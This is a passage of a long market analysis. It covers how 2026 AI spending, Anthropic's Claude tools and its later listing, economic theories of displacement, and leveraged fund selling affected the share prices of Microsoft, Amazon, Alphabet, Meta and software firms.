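The difference was Meta's revenue, which was 24 per cent higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Meta showed 18 per cent more advertisements and charged 6 per cent more for each. It also expected its operating profit in 2026 to exceed that of 2025 despite the spending. Total expenses had grown 40 per cent and the operating margin had dropped from 48 to 41 per cent, but investors seem to have decided that AI was already improving the advertising business and that more of it would help.

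So, as the formula predicts, higher spending doesn't automatically lower a share price. Alphabet's small fall fits this too, because its cloud revenue had grown 48 per cent, twice as fast as Amazon's. Amazon had the slowest cloud growth of the three and the highest planned spending.

But Meta had lost all of that gain by 13 February, although its spending plan hadn't changed. According to Oninvest, the Financial Times attributed the reversal to the wider market sell-off. Alphabet's and Amazon's announcements may also have made Meta's plan look riskier, since the companies would all be competing for the same chips, electricity and AI customers. Anthony Saglimbene of Ameriprise, who spoke to Wittenstein and Vlastelica, thought investors had lost patience with the whole group. They used to be content with a payoff at some point in the future, he said, and "now they want to know more immediately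 when the payback will come".

Apple provides weaker evidence of the same effect. It spent only about $12 billion on capital projects in 2025 and pays to use Google's AI models instead of building everything itself. Its shares rose 7.5 per cent after its results, while those of the big spenders were falling. But Apple had also just reported record sales, and its shares fell sharply on 12 February without any change in its spending.

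### The case that the spending would pay off

The companies argued that demand exceeded their computing power. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected this to remain true of his company throughout 2026, and Google's cloud business had a $240 billion backlog of signed orders, more than double the figure a year before. Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, predicted a "strong long-term return on invested capital". The signed orders are better evidence than the forecasts, because executives who have just committed hundreds of billions of dollars are unlikely to express doubts.

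Most analysts who followed Amazon and Microsoft still recommended buying the shares after the fall. Oninvest counted 70 of 74 for Amazon and 60 of 64 for Microsoft. Yung-Yu Ma, chief investment strategist at PNC, told Reuters that it was an open question whether the companies were spending far too much, but that he expected some of the negativity to ease.

### What the results to September 2026 showed

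Cloud revenue did follow, and faster than many investors had feared in February. Growth accelerated at all three companies that rent out computing power.

| Company | Cloud growth, last quarter of 2025 | Cloud growth, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Shares after the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 24 per cent | 39 per cent | Negative | Down about 7 per cent in late trading |
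| Alphabet | 48 per cent | 103 per cent | −$9.1 billion | Down almost 13 per cent the next day |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 39 per cent | 48 per cent | About +$18.6 billion | Up about 4 per cent in late trading |

The growth was also profitable. Operating profit at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, an annualised increase of about $25 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). By the payback formula, the $131.8 billion that Amazon spent in 2025 has to bring in about $30 billion a year. Operating profit is calculated after depreciation, so the increase in cash was probably higher than $25 billion, and the cloud business alone may already have been covering the cost of the 2025 equipment. This comparison favours Amazon, because it ignores tax and includes some growth that would have come without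 the new data centres. Even so, it makes it hard to argue that the money was simply being wasted.

Spending grew even faster. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its spending plan for the year to $220 billion in July. Its free cash flow over the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion. Equipment worth $220 billion has to bring in another $50 billion a year. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined spending in the third quarter at more than $210 billion, 84 per cent above a year earlier, and their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Their free cash flow over twelve months had dropped by 70 per cent, to $62 billion, and was negative for the quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

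UBS had expected spending growth to slow, but the companies told investors to expect another large increase in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the total could reach $1 trillion. As long as spending rises sharply each year, free cash flow will look bad even if the earlier investments are paying off. Investors won't learn the full return until spending levels off.

Meta's return on its spending is harder to measure, because it has no large cloud business and most of the benefit is mixed in with its advertising revenue. Meta said its new Muse models were very expensive to run, but expected to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

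### The same worry in the autumn

Investors again treated the companies differently when these results came out. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value on 29 October, its worst trading day ever. Overspending can't be the whole reason, because Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was $51.4 billion, against a forecast of $55.8 billion, according to a Chinese business-news report by 罗 (2026), *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期*. But Google's search revenue grew only 12 per cent when analysts had expected 15, and some investors feared that AI was taking its users. Microsoft also spent less than analysts had predicted, but it beat their forecasts for revenue and profit, and its shares rose.

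The wider market had already started to fall. On 22 October the Nasdaq composite had its steepest one-day drop since June. On 5 November it lost 5.5 per cent, which left it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed that day's selling partly to the same doubts about returns on AI spending as in February, and partly to worries about how companies would finance it. Investors also wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. The index fell again on 4 December and closed slightly below its 5 November level.

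The worry about financing had a firmer basis by November. In February, investors had forecasts of how the spending would affect free cash flow, but by November three of the four companies had reported a quarter in which they spent more than their operations brought in. Chip suppliers' shares fell sharply too, and an index of them lost a quarter of its value over October and November. If investors had worried only that the developers were spending too much, these shares should have held up better, since that spending is the suppliers' income. Their fall suggests that investors had also begun to fear that the spending would not last.

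## Developers that also sell threatened software or compete with Anthropic

Worries about spending would have hurt the listed developers whatever Anthropic released. But the legal plug-in could also harm some of them directly, by drawing customers away from their office software and AI assistants or by weakening software firms that rent their data centres. Microsoft is exposed in all these ways, and the other developers are much less exposed.

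### Office software sold by the seat

A little over half of Microsoft's operating profit comes from the division that includes its office software, LinkedIn and the Dynamics business software. Microsoft reported that the division had revenue of $34.1 billion and an operating margin of 60 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, which amounts to an operating profit of about $20.5 billion.

Businesses were paying for more than 450 million seats of Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. Like other software firms, Microsoft would lose some seats if customers needed fewer staff. An agent might also produce a spreadsheet or slide deck without opening Excel or PowerPoint, which would give the remaining staff less use for those programs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had used this argument against other companies' business software, and theCUBE Research, a technology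 research firm, thought it now applied to Office.

None of this had happened yet. The number of seats was still growing by 6 per cent a year, and revenue from them by 14 per cent at constant exchange rates. More than half of the revenue growth therefore came from customers paying more per seat. Such increases are hard to sustain if customers start to doubt they need the software.

Alphabet also sells an office package, Google Workspace, but earns most of its money from advertising. Amazon and Meta sell very little office software, so the threat to per-user software licenses can't explain why their shares fell.

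### Claude and Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that businesses can add to a seat for an extra fee. Holmes reports in *Microsoft Moves to Respond to New Threats From Anthropic* that within days of Cowork's launch in January, before the plug-ins came out, Microsoft's product leaders were telling colleagues that Cowork looked like a competitor to Copilot.

On 28 January Microsoft said it had 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3 per cent of its 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) notes that Microsoft had not given a figure before, and that this one excludes consumer subscriptions and people using Copilot Chat. Although Microsoft added over 160 per cent more Copilot seats that quarter than in the same quarter a year earlier, Ford and Reinicke used Copilot as an example of software companies' disappointing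 results with their own AI tools.

Copilot's existing income was too small to matter much. Even if every Copilot seat brought in $30 a month, that would be $5.4 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. But if a third of the 450 million seats had Copilot at that price, it would bring in $54 billion a year. Investors who had counted on something like this had good reason to sell when a rival product appeared, even if no customer had cancelled.

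Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, made this case when he downgraded the shares on 9 February. Finviz's *Melius Downgrades Microsoft (MSFT) to Hold* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had developed Cowork in ten days and that most people thought it worked better with Excel than Copilot did. He thought Microsoft might have to give Copilot away "just to stay relevant". A free Copilot would still use processors that Microsoft could otherwise rent to Azure customers. Azure got only the processors left over from Microsoft's own products and research, so competition from Claude could also slow Azure's growth.

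Microsoft's shares rose about 3 per cent on the day of that downgrade, so it didn't set off any selling. An earlier downgrade, by Brad Riback of the bank Stifel, may have done so. Oninvest's *Microsoft stock received its second downgrade in a week. What went wrong?* dates it to 4 February. The Barron's article *Microsoft Stock Gets a Rare Downgrade* mentioned it alongside Anthropic's growing momentum and the strong results Alphabet had published that evening for Google's cloud business and its Gemini AI models.

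If investors thought Google was winning customers from its rivals, that would help to explain why Microsoft fell 5 per cent on 5 February while Alphabet ended the day almost unchanged. Amazon, Google's other big competitor in cloud computing, fell by about as much as Microsoft.

### Software firms as cloud customers

Many threatened firms run their products on computers rented from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Adobe, for example, uses Microsoft's Azure. If these firms lose customers, they need less computing power, and the cloud companies lose revenue.

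None of the cloud companies publishes the share of its revenue that comes from software firms. If these firms provided a fifth of Azure's revenue and cut their spending by 10 per cent, Azure would lose 2 per cent of its revenue. That isn't much for a business growing by 39 per cent a year, but investors were very sensitive to small changes in that growth rate. Barchart's *The Great AI Reshuffle of 2026* (2026) attributes Microsoft's 10 per cent fall on 29 January to a slowdown in Azure's growth from 40 to 39 per cent.

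There is a good case that cloud companies gain overall. When a lawyer uses Claude instead of a legal program, Claude also has to run in a data centre, and it probably needs more computing power. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying computing power from Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft also sells access to Claude through Foundry, its service for businesses that build their own AI tools. By January more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models there, and the number doubled in the following quarter.

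For Amazon this is almost entirely a gain, because it has no large office software business to lose. Microsoft has to weigh the gain against lost sales of office software, which is more profitable than cloud services. Its cloud division had an operating margin of 42 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the division that includes Office. At those margins, Microsoft needs about $1.43 of new cloud revenue to replace the profit on each dollar of lost office revenue. The figure is probably higher, because most of the cost of making software remains when a customer leaves. Microsoft gets no cloud revenue if the customer's work runs on Claude in an Amazon or Google data centre.

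Azure's growth rose after February, to 40 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 43 per cent in the second and 48 per cent in the third. Any business Azure lost from struggling software firms was too small to show in these figures.

### The OpenAI contracts

Separately, Microsoft's shareholders worried about its reliance on one customer, OpenAI, which accounted for 45 per cent of the company's $625 billion order backlog at the end of 2025. The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* (2026) puts that share at $281.3 billion, to be spent over several years.

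If OpenAI can't pay, Microsoft could be left with data centres it built for a customer that can't afford to use them. This risk is separate from the risk that agents destroy the market for office software such as Microsoft 365, and either could happen without the other.

When Brent Thill of Jefferies asked about the OpenAI contracts on 28 January, Hood said little more about OpenAI than that it was "a great partnership". She mostly talked about the other 55 per cent, which she said was worth roughly $350 billion, came from a wide range of customers and had grown 28 per cent in a year. Neowin's *Microsoft's $81B quarter not enough to offset record AI spending* points out that that 55 per cent also includes Anthropic's commitment, so some of the growth came from another AI lab.

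The two worries also differ in timing. Microsoft disclosed the 45 per cent figure on 28 January, so it could have contributed to the next day's fall, but the plug-in had not yet been released. The worries are still connected, because if Claude takes customers from OpenAI, OpenAI has less money to pay Microsoft. An investor impressed by Anthropic's tools might therefore have worried more about the backlog, but the plug-in's release did not change OpenAI's contracts.

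Microsoft depended on OpenAI much more for future revenue than for current revenue. Microsoft said that nearly 90 per cent of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than the companies building the most advanced models. The backlog grew to $678 billion by the end of June, and all of that quarter's increase came from those other customers. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that in October Nadella dismissed the idea of relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity". He seemed to mean rival cloud companies, but Microsoft's shareholders had raised much the same objection in January.

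### Microsoft's weight in the software indices

Reports that "software shares fell" usually include Microsoft. Dhillon (2026), in *StarMine Spotlight (#006)*, an analysis for the data company LSEG, puts Microsoft at roughly 55 per cent of the market value of the S&P 500's software and services group in mid-February, more than the other 29 members combined. Microsoft also made up 48 per cent of a similar index from MSCI (2025) in April 2025.

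In an index weighted by market value, each company's contribution to a move is

contribution = weight × percentage change in its shares

On 3 February the S&P index fell about 4 per cent and Microsoft fell 2.9 per cent. Microsoft made up 55 per cent of the index, so it contributed 1.6 percentage points, or 40 per cent, of the index's fall. The other companies must have fallen by an average of about 5.3 per cent.

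This is more than the earlier figure of nearly a third, which was Microsoft's loss divided by the $285 billion total. If Microsoft was 55 per cent of the index, a 4 per cent fall in the index would have cost investors about $230 billion, so the $285 billion probably includes some companies outside it.

Microsoft accounted for even more of the index's fall on other days. Its 10 per cent drop on 29 January would by itself have lowered the index by 5.5 per cent. Singh reports in *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption* that partway through trading on 5 February, the index was down 2.8 per cent and Microsoft 2.6 per cent. Microsoft accounted for about half of the index's fall at that point.

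Singh also reports that the index was on course to have lost more than $950 billion since 28 January. Microsoft's shares were about $78 below their price on that date, a loss of some $580 billion, so one listed developer accounted for about 60 per cent of what looked like a collapse in software. Treating the $950 billion as the damage done by Anthropic's tools, and Microsoft's fall as a separate loss, would therefore count Microsoft twice.

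The iShares software fund better reflects what happened to the threatened firms, because Microsoft makes up only about 9 per cent of it. On 3 February Microsoft accounted for less than 0.3 percentage points of the fund's 4.6 per cent fall. Microsoft has more effect on the dollar total for the companies in the fund, which counts its whole market value however little of its stock the fund holds.

Microsoft's weight in the S&P group in some ways concealed how bad the software sell-off was, rather than creating it. By mid-February the group was 26.8 per cent below its highest level of the past year, but the median company in it was 37.6 per cent below its own peak.

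### Copilot and office software after February

Microsoft's later results did not show customers abandoning its office software. The growth rates below compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, at constant exchange rates.

| Quarter ending | Paid Copilot seats | Growth in Microsoft 365 business seats | Growth in revenue from those seats | Growth in Dynamics revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
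| December 2025 | 15 million | 6 per cent | 14 per cent | 17 per cent |
| March 2026 | Over 20 million | 6 per cent | 15 per cent | 17 per cent |
| June 2026 | Over 30 million | 6 per cent | 14 per cent | 12 per cent |
| September 2026 | No figure given | – | 18 per cent | – |

Copilot's paid seats doubled in six months, although they made up only about 7 per cent of the total. In October, Microsoft gave no new seat figure but said that daily Copilot users had risen by nearly 50 per cent in a quarter. The 18 per cent revenue growth, from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release, is the fastest in the table. Reitzes' fear that the company would have to give Copilot away had not come true.

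This is only moderately reassuring for shareholders, because the fear in February was mostly about later years. Dhillon found that analysts' forecasts of software companies' profits over the next twelve months were at a record high even as the shares fell. Also, the new seats came mainly from small businesses and frontline workers, who buy cheaper versions.

Microsoft responded to Cowork partly by adopting it. On 9 March it announced Copilot Cowork, an agent that runs on Anthropic's AI. *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes the launch as an attempt to calm investors who feared for software companies. Microsoft also changed how it charges. In April Microsoft (2026) told analysts that all its per-user businesses would become "a per-user and usage business", and in July it began billing customers for the work Copilot Cowork does. If an agent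 replaces a customer's employee, Microsoft may lose that employee's subscription but can charge for the agent's work, provided the customer chooses Microsoft's agent.

Dynamics, which competes with Salesforce, had more trouble with this change. Hood said in April that renewals had been weaker because customers were dividing their spending between seats and usage. Growth slowed to 12 per cent the next quarter, partly because the same quarter a year earlier had been strong, and sales to customer-relations departments were taking longer to complete. Of all Microsoft's products, Dynamics has the results that look most like what investors had feared in February.

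## Why Anthropic's gain did not lift listed shares

When Claude takes business from Microsoft or Thomson Reuters, Anthropic's owners should gain part of what those companies' shareholders lose. Anthropic wasn't listed in February 2026, so the stock market could fall even if AI was making company owners richer overall.

### Computers and the stock market of the 1970s

The economists Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic made this argument about computers in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (1999). American shares were worth more than a year of the country's output in 1972 but less than half a year's output by 1974, and they stayed low for about a decade. Greenwood and Jovanovic proposed that investors saw the new technology coming in the early 1970s and realised that the companies then on the stock market would use it badly. The companies that would use it well were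 still private or did not exist. Investors marked down the old companies straight away, and the market recovered only as the new ones grew and sold shares to the public.

Suppose all listed companies together are worth 100. A new technology raises the value of all companies, listed and private, to 110, but one private start-up accounts for 25 of that. The listed companies are now worth 85, so the stock market has fallen by 15 per cent while companies as a whole have become 10 per cent more valuable. When the start-up lists, the total value of the market rises to 110, but a share index doesn't jump because index providers adjust for companies that join. Anyone who held only the old companies is still 15 per cent poorer.

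In a 2001 follow-up, Bart Hobijn and Jovanovic found that the shares that fell most in the 1970s were in industries that later invested heavily in computers. If the oil crisis that began in late 1973 had caused the fall, the industries that used the most energy would be expected to have done worst. Hobijn and Jovanovic also argued that managers of established companies resisted the new technology, and that takeovers did not force many of them to change until the mid-1980s.

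The theory requires a lot of foresight from investors in 1973, who had to anticipate companies and products that were a decade away. Investors in 2026 needed much less. Anthropic already existed, and its sales were running at $14 billion a year by February, according to Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*

But the losers in this theory are established companies that use a new technology badly. That might describe some of the threatened firms, but it's a poor description of Amazon and Alphabet, which build AI models, rent out the computers that run them and own part of Anthropic. Also, one company's gain doesn't by itself lower another's share price. Anthropic's private ownership can explain why nothing offset the fall in listed shares, but not the fall itself.

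### How much Anthropic's owners gained

The February funding round, led by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue, gives a rough measure of the missing gain. The $380 billion valuation was "post-money", which means that it included the $30 billion of new cash. The company that the earlier owners already held was therefore worth $350 billion. In September 2025 investors had valued it at $183 billion, so the earlier owners had gained

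$380 billion − $30 billion − $183 billion = $167 billion

Someone who owned 10 per cent of Anthropic in September would have gained about $17 billion. The new shares reduce that holding to 9.2 per cent of the company but do not lower its value, because Anthropic received the $30 billion in exchange. Any shares Anthropic issued to employees or other investors between the two rounds would make the gain somewhat smaller.

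Almost all of this $167 billion gain, though, arose more than two months before the legal plug-in came out. CNBC reported in November 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion, that the deal valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, the same as the February price before the new money. The earlier owners thus gained close to nothing between November and February. Investors also usually agree on the price of a funding round some time before the company announces it. The $380 billion valuation therefore does not measure what the plug-in was worth to Anthropic.

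Later prices suggest that Anthropic's owners did gain enormously, but after the sell-off.

| Date | Valuation, including new money | New money | Gain to earlier owners since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $13 billion | – |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $30 billion | $167 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $65 billion | $520 billion |
| November 2026 (listing) | $1.5 trillion | About $105 billion | Roughly $430 billion |

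Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. If some investors foresaw this growth in early February, they had good reason to sell shares in Anthropic's competitors.

These valuations probably overstate what all the shares were worth. Peterson points out that investors in funding rounds usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. The headline figure applies the preferred share price to every share. Some of the investors also sell computing power to Anthropic, so they might accept a high share price in the hope of getting more business.

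If Anthropic had been listed on 3 February at $350 billion, its shares would have had to rise by about 80 per cent in one session to offset the $285 billion that American software companies lost that day. A rise that large seems implausible for an add-on that legal technologists considered easy to copy. So either investors overreacted, or they expected much of the benefit to go to others, such as customers who would pay less for software and legal work. Most companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, as one would expect if customers gained. But their shares might also have risen because investors who sold technology shares had to put the money somewhere.

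### Why the stakes of Amazon and Alphabet did not help

Stock market investors could own part of Anthropic indirectly, through two listed developers with large stakes in it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives the stakes in November, after several more share sales, as 14.6 per cent for Amazon and 13.4 per cent for Google. For February, a stake of 10 per cent is enough to show how small a part of Anthropic's gain a listed owner would receive.

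At the February valuation, a 10 per cent stake in Anthropic was worth $38 billion. Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion, so $100 of Alphabet shares included about $1 of Anthropic. If the stake gained $17 billion, Alphabet's shares should have risen by about 0.4 per cent, less than they move on an ordinary day.

Between 28 January and 13 February, Alphabet lost roughly $360 billion of market value and Amazon more than $400 billion. A gain of $17 billion would offset less than 5 per cent of either loss, and most of that gain was already known. Anthropic's value would have had to rise by $3.6 trillion in two weeks for a 10 per cent stake to offset Alphabet's whole loss.

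At Anthropic's later listing price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. The two companies had paid roughly $51 billion for them, so their paper gain was nearly $260 billion, about a third of the market value they lost in the February sell-off. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into more shares under certain conditions, which would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all. Even so, Amazon and Alphabet investors who foresaw all this in February would have recovered only part of their losses.

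Google and Amazon benefit from Anthropic as suppliers as well as shareholders. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon over the ten years from May 2026, whether or not it uses the computing power. That averages about $17 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also keep a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud services, and these sales made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

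These are large sums, but Amazon plans to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone, nearly twice what Anthropic has promised to pay it over ten years. Both commitments also began after February. An investor could have expected Anthropic to do very well and still have sold Amazon's shares on 6 February because the spending plan seemed too expensive.

### AI shares as insurance

One theory implies that listed AI shares should have risen in February. It builds on *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (2012), by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas. In their model, innovation makes the economy richer, but new products take sales from existing firms and make older workers' skills less valuable. Most of the gains go to the innovators, and existing investors can't buy a share of them in advance because the innovators have not yet entered the economy. Investors therefore risk becoming poorer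 while the economy grows, and spreading their money across all listed companies doesn't remove this risk, which the paper calls displacement risk. Shares in fast-growing companies offer some protection, so investors will pay more for them and accept a lower average return.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this to AI. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents then wrote everything in the paper except the preface. In the model, each period carries a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Founders and early investors own much of the AI industry privately. The typical household can buy only listed AI shares, so these are its best available insurance against a singularity.

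Under the paper's main assumptions, a singularity raises the economy's total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 per cent less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Dividends from listed AI companies more than triple, because they rise from 15 to 32 per cent of an economy that is 50 per cent larger. Dividends from other listed companies rise by 20 per cent.

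The model assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to people who consume less, with its value proportional to consumption raised to the power of −4. A dollar that arrives after a singularity is therefore worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to the household as one that arrives without it. Listed AI shares pay out most when the household most needs the money. If the chance of a singularity is 1 per cent in each period, investors in the model pay about twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. Most of this premium would disappear if investors could buy the private shares.

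The fall in listed AI shares in February doesn't fit a simple version of this theory. If Anthropic's tools convinced investors that AI would displace more people and companies, the insurance these shares provide should have become more valuable and their prices should have risen. With these assumptions and no risk of human extinction, even the shares of non-AI companies should rise relative to their dividends when a singularity becomes more likely. In a singularity, their dividends grow to 1.2 times their old level and each dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to the household, so the payout is worth about 3.8 times as much as it would be without one.

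The listed developers fell much less than the threatened firms on 3 February, but this isn't much evidence for the insurance motive. The model predicts a growing gap between AI shares and others, as does any theory in which AI is worse for Thomson Reuters than for Alphabet.

A more promising version is that investors decided listed AI shares were worse insurance than they had thought. In the model, these shares are worth a premium only because their dividends become a larger part of the economy after a singularity. If private labs take all of that growth, Microsoft's shares protect the household no better than any other company's. Anthropic's move from supplying software companies to selling directly to their customers might have persuaded some investors that private labs would take it.

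If so, companies that owned part of Anthropic should have fallen less than Meta, which owned none of it. On 3 February, Alphabet fell less than Meta, but Amazon fell about as much as Meta. Between 28 January and 13 February, Amazon lost more than 16 per cent and Meta 4 per cent. Both announced big spending plans in that period, so this is not a clean test, but it gives the theory little support. The model also concerns a rare event that would transform the whole economy, and a fortnight of trading provides little evidence of how investors value protection against that.

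### Zhipu, MiniMax and SoftBank

The listed companies most like Anthropic were Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers that had listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They are far smaller than Microsoft or Amazon and have no office software business to lose. Their shares rose sharply in mid-February while the big American developers' shares were falling, which makes it unlikely that investors everywhere had turned against companies that build AI.

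But both companies released new flagship models in the week of 9 February, and Zhipu also raised the price of its subscription for programmers. These announcements can explain the rises on their own. If only one company had released a model, a rise in the other's shares would have suggested enthusiasm for the whole sector, but the releases came too close together to make that comparison. Only a small part of each company's shares was available to trade, which tends to exaggerate price moves. Neither company was likely to profit from American lawyers switching to Claude.

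Stock market investors could own part of OpenAI through SoftBank, which held roughly a tenth of the company. City AM listed SoftBank's shares among those that fell on 12 February, even though OpenAI's share price was rising. According to Peterson, SoftBank agreed on 27 February to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion, not counting new money. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025.

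SoftBank, a listed company with a large stake in OpenAI, fell along with the developers. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors wanted any stake they could get in a successful private lab, because SoftBank's shares had other reasons to fall. It published quarterly results on 12 February, most of the market fell that day, and its shareholders had long worried about how it would pay for its investments. Its shares are also a poor substitute for Anthropic's, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and investors who thought Claude was winning customers had a reason to sell SoftBank.

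### Anthropic's listing in November

Anthropic had no daily share price until 19 November. It had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but set the price at $83 because demand was strong. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. A separate private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others at the same price raised another $26 billion.

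| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 24 November, lowest point | $75.61 |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the first-day close, and Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) gives both prices for 24 November. Anyone who bought at the first trade and sold at the 24 November close lost 27 per cent in less than a week. The shares then rose for six sessions in a row (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026).

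Anthropic's shares had risen 46 per cent from the offer price by 3 December, yet MarketWatch puts its market value that day at $1.58 trillion, barely more than the $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The two values are based on different share counts. The $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares and seems to include those that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees and holders of its notes. MarketWatch counts about 13 billion. On the larger count, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 3 December.

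If Anthropic had been listed in February, investors who thought the whole industry was overspending might well have sold its shares along with those of the other developers. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) attributes the November fall in Anthropic's shares to a wider sell-off in technology shares, during which investors worried about high AI valuations and the cost of computing power. Anthropic is heavily exposed to that cost. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's leases and other deals require it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months.

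The share price of a newly listed company is often erratic, so the November fall isn't strong evidence either. On 23 November Anthropic's shares fell while other AI shares rallied, after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive. Index funds, which have to buy the shares in the indices they follow, may also have contributed to the later rise. The index company MSCI planned to add Anthropic at the end of November, and Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. Reuters cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30 per cent of the offered shares by the end of the year.

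The offering covered only about 8 per cent of the 13 billion shares, so founders, employees, early investors, Amazon and Google still own most of Anthropic. Much of the gain also came before the public could buy. The February round valued the company at $380 billion, and it was worth about four times as much at the offering nine months later, though new share issues in between somewhat reduced the return for investors in that round. On this point February resembles the 1970s as Greenwood and Jovanovic described them. People who owned only listed shares bore the losses of the threatened firms and got very little of Anthropic's growth.

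A share price for Anthropic, which was not listed, would have been especially useful on 5 February for working out why Microsoft and Amazon each fell by about 5 per cent. Anthropic's shares should have risen if investors were selling because Claude was taking customers from other companies, but should probably have fallen with the rest if investors were selling because AI had become too expensive to build.

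## How selling spread through shared owners and lenders

Shares in Microsoft and Amazon each fell about 5 per cent on 5 February, before either company had published anything new. Shares can fall without news about the company if their owners lose money elsewhere and have to sell. Many investors owned shares in both the threatened firms and listed AI developers, so losses on the threatened firms might have led them to sell their shares in the developers.

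### Why a fund sells shares that have not fallen

Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares, half in software firms and half in listed AI developers. Software shares fall by 20 per cent and the developers' shares don't move. The fund now holds $180 of shares and still owes $100, so it has $80 of its own money. It started with $2 of shares for every dollar of its own and now has $2.25. If its lender or its own rules limit it to $2, it can hold only $160 of shares, so it has to sell $20 worth and use the proceeds to repay debt.

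If the fund sells part of each holding in proportion to its size, about $11 of the $20 comes from selling the developers' shares, which had not fallen. The manager may well sell more of these shares, because Microsoft and Amazon are easy to sell quickly.

More generally, take a fund with *E* of its own money and *L* times that amount in shares. If its shares lose a fraction *x* of their value, it has to sell

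sale = L × (L − 1) × x × E

At three to one, the same 10 per cent loss forces the fund to sell $60 of shares instead of $20. These sales can push prices down and cause more sales. If the remaining $160 of shares in the first example lose 1 per cent, the fund has to sell another $1.60.

This feedback soon fades if each sale moves prices only slightly, but in early February the market was less able to absorb sales. Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs traders* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that the value of S&P 500 orders waiting at the best available price had dropped to about $4.1 million, from an average of $13.7 million earlier in the year, so a sale of a given size would have moved prices further. Goldman also thought that options dealers now had to protect themselves by selling as prices fell and buying as they rose, which makes moves larger in both directions.

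### What hedge funds lost and sold

Hedge funds borrow heavily, so they are the obvious candidates for forced selling. Goldman Sachs (2026), which lends to many of them, found that at the end of 2025 their total positions were at a record high relative to their own money. The "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up about 19 per cent of their net holdings of American shares, up from 11 per cent the previous April.

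Hedge funds' net holdings of software shares had fallen to a five-year low in 2025, while their net holdings of chip shares were at a five-year high. Many hedge funds therefore had little to lose from a software crash, and some profited by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. The Wealth Advisor's *Hedge Funds Made $24 Billion Shorting Software Stocks So Far In 2026* (2026) attributes the $24 billion figure to the data company S3 Partners.

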